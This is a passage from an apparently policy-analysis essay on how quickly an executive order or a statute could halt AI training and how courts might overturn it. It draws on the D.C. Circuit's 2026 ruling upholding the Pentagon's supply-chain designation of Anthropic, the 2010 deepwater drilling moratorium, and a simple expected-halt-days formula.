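| Evidence of retaliation | Persuaded the judge | Did not persuade the majority |
| Lack of a hearing beforehand | Violated due process | Excused because of urgency |
| Result | Blocked on 26 March, struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

The wording of the statutes explains some of the difference. The 2018 Act covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that a supplier can manipulate a product without intending harm, and that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

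But the judges also read similar events differently. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because contract talks failed, not because Anthropic spoke out. It excused the lack of advance process partly because war with Iran began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress wrote the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

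On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. That prediction may be too optimistic, because in early December the full court declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations (Lotshaw, 2026, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*).

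### What makes a halt easy or hard to overturn

A developer's best argument would usually be that the official had no authority to order the halt. Judges could rule on this quickly because they can decide it from the statute without weighing evidence about AI. The argument would be strongest if a president relied only on an emergency declaration, and weakest if the halt rested on a new statute that explicitly mentioned AI training.

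A thin record is also a serious weakness. The government's only explanation for the section 3252 designation was a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. An emergency halt would also have a short record, but an official could avoid these faults by attaching the test results, explaining in a page or two why they require a halt, and signing the order only after reading them. If the government instead announced the halt on social media and then asked staff for reasons, a court could rule against it on the same grounds.

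Signs of retaliation would be most damaging if the developer had recently criticised the government. The government's best defence would be evaluation results that predate the criticism, because they would help show that it would have ordered the halt anyway. Treating other developers with similar results the same way would also help show this.

Classified evidence can make a halt harder to challenge in court. When the Global Relief Foundation, a charity, contested the Treasury's 2001 freeze of its assets, the appeals court let the government show classified evidence to the judges alone, so the charity had to answer accusations it couldn't read. A developer would be better placed because it would know its own model's test results, but it couldn't easily rebut secret intelligence about a foreign plot to steal the weights.

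The government cannot keep all of its evidence secret, though. In one case, the president ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up several wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Almost two years later, in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

Limits on judicial review, such as those on challenges to export-control letters, also make it harder for a court to lift a halt. A statute that sends every challenge to one appeals court gives weaker protection, since that court can still strike down the order.

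Even a developer that wins may not get the halt lifted. If an agency has made a mistake that it could fix, a court can return the decision to the agency and leave it in force meanwhile. Judges consider how serious the mistake was and how much disruption cancelling the decision would cause. An appeals court once left a flawed pollution decision in place because cancelling it could have caused blackouts. Lin refused to leave the Pentagon's decision in force because its errors concerned the substance of the law and the Pentagon had shown no harm from the injunction. A court might well leave a halt in force if the agency had skipped a required step but had strong evidence of danger.

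The D.C. Circuit doesn't accept every claim of emergency. In May 2025 the Energy Department issued an emergency order keeping a Michigan coal plant open past its planned retirement, and it then renewed the order for up to 90 days at a time. The court struck down one of these emergency orders in 2026 and refused on 4 December to reconsider (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). By then the plant had run about 18 months longer than its owner had planned.

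### The drilling moratorium that came back

In 2010 the federal government halted deepwater oil drilling, lost in court, and halted it again. The Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April, killing 11 workers. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month moratorium on drilling in more than 500 feet of water, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells.

A judge in New Orleans, Martin Feldman, blocked the drilling moratorium on 22 June in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, 25 days after it began. The companies that sued mostly supplied ships and services to the rigs. Cloud providers and data-centre owners might likewise challenge a halt on training, even if the developer preferred to negotiate.

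A statute let Salazar suspend drilling to prevent serious harm, but Feldman found the department's record inadequate. The department hadn't explained why the failure of one rig made all the others dangerous, or why it had chosen 500 feet as the cutoff. The department's report had also implied that outside engineers supported the moratorium, when they had reviewed a different recommendation. An agency that halted every developer's training because of one model's test results would likewise have to explain why the other runs were dangerous.

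On 8 July an appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's ruling, partly because the government hadn't shown that anyone was about to resume drilling. Salazar had promised a new moratorium, and few companies wanted to restart an expensive rig for a week or two. Training is much easier to restart, so a developer would be more likely to resume before a new halt took effect.

Salazar issued the new moratorium on 12 July and lifted it on 12 October. It restricted drilling by type of equipment instead of by depth, and it came with more evidence and a longer explanation. The two moratoriums were in force for 117 of the 137 days between 28 May and 12 October, even though the government had lost in court and failed to get a stay. Feldman later held the department in contempt for its conduct after his ruling, but a divided appeals court reversed him in 2012 because he had never forbidden a new moratorium.

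### How many days of halt each route might produce

A simple formula combines the time to bind with the time to reversal. It uses four quantities:

- *H* is the horizon, the number of days after the danger signal that we care about.
- *b* is the time to bind, in days.
- *p* is the chance that a court cancels the halt within the horizon.
- *r* is the time to reversal if it does, which can't be longer than *H* − *b*.

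If no court cancels the halt, it lasts for *H* − *b* days. If a court does, it lasts for *r* days. The expected number of halted days is therefore:

(1 − *p*)(*H* − *b*) + *p* × *r*

Suppose an executive order takes one day to bind and has a 50% chance of being reversed 27 days later, the interval in Anthropic's California case. Suppose a statute takes 30 days to bind and has a 10% chance of being reversed 30 days later. All these values are invented except the 27 days. Over a 90-day horizon, the order would halt training for an expected 58 days (0.5 × 89 + 0.5 × 27) and the statute for 57 (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30).

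A government could also sign the order immediately and replace it with the statute on day 30. In the first month, the order would add 28 days (0.5 × 29 + 0.5 × 27) to whatever the statute achieves later.

| Horizon | Order alone | Statute alone | Order, then statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 58 | 57 | 85 |
| 365 days | 196 | 305 | 333 |

With these values, the order is better against a training run that will finish within about 93 days, and the statute is better if the danger will last longer. Using both is better than using either alone because the order covers the weeks when Congress is still voting. If a court cancelled the order on day 28, the developer could train for only two days before the statute took effect.

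The result depends heavily on the order's chance of reversal. If that chance were below about 18%, the order alone would beat the statute even over a year. A slow court would have a similar effect, because a halt that lasted 384 days, as the emergency tariffs did, would outlast the one-year horizon.

Most importantly, the formula omits the chance that Congress passes nothing. Suppose Congress has only a 20% chance of passing the statute within 30 days and otherwise doesn't pass it that year. Over a year, the statute alone then gives an expected 61 days of halt, the order alone gives 196, and the combination gives about 223. The statute alone would beat the order only if Congress had at least a 64% chance of passing it within 30 days. That seems far too optimistic without a disaster, so a government facing real signs of danger would have good reason to sign the order first.

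The formula also accounts for only one court decision, but a higher court could restore the halt, or the government could reissue it, as Salazar did. It does not cover a developer that disobeys, a president who declines to enforce the law, or an order that binds one company while its rivals keep training.

Finally, the formula gives every halted day the same value. Stopping a run the day before it produces a dangerous model could matter more than the following six months of the halt, which would favour the faster route. But some danger signals will be false alarms, and in those cases each extra day hurts the developer without improving safety, so a quick route to court would be an advantage.
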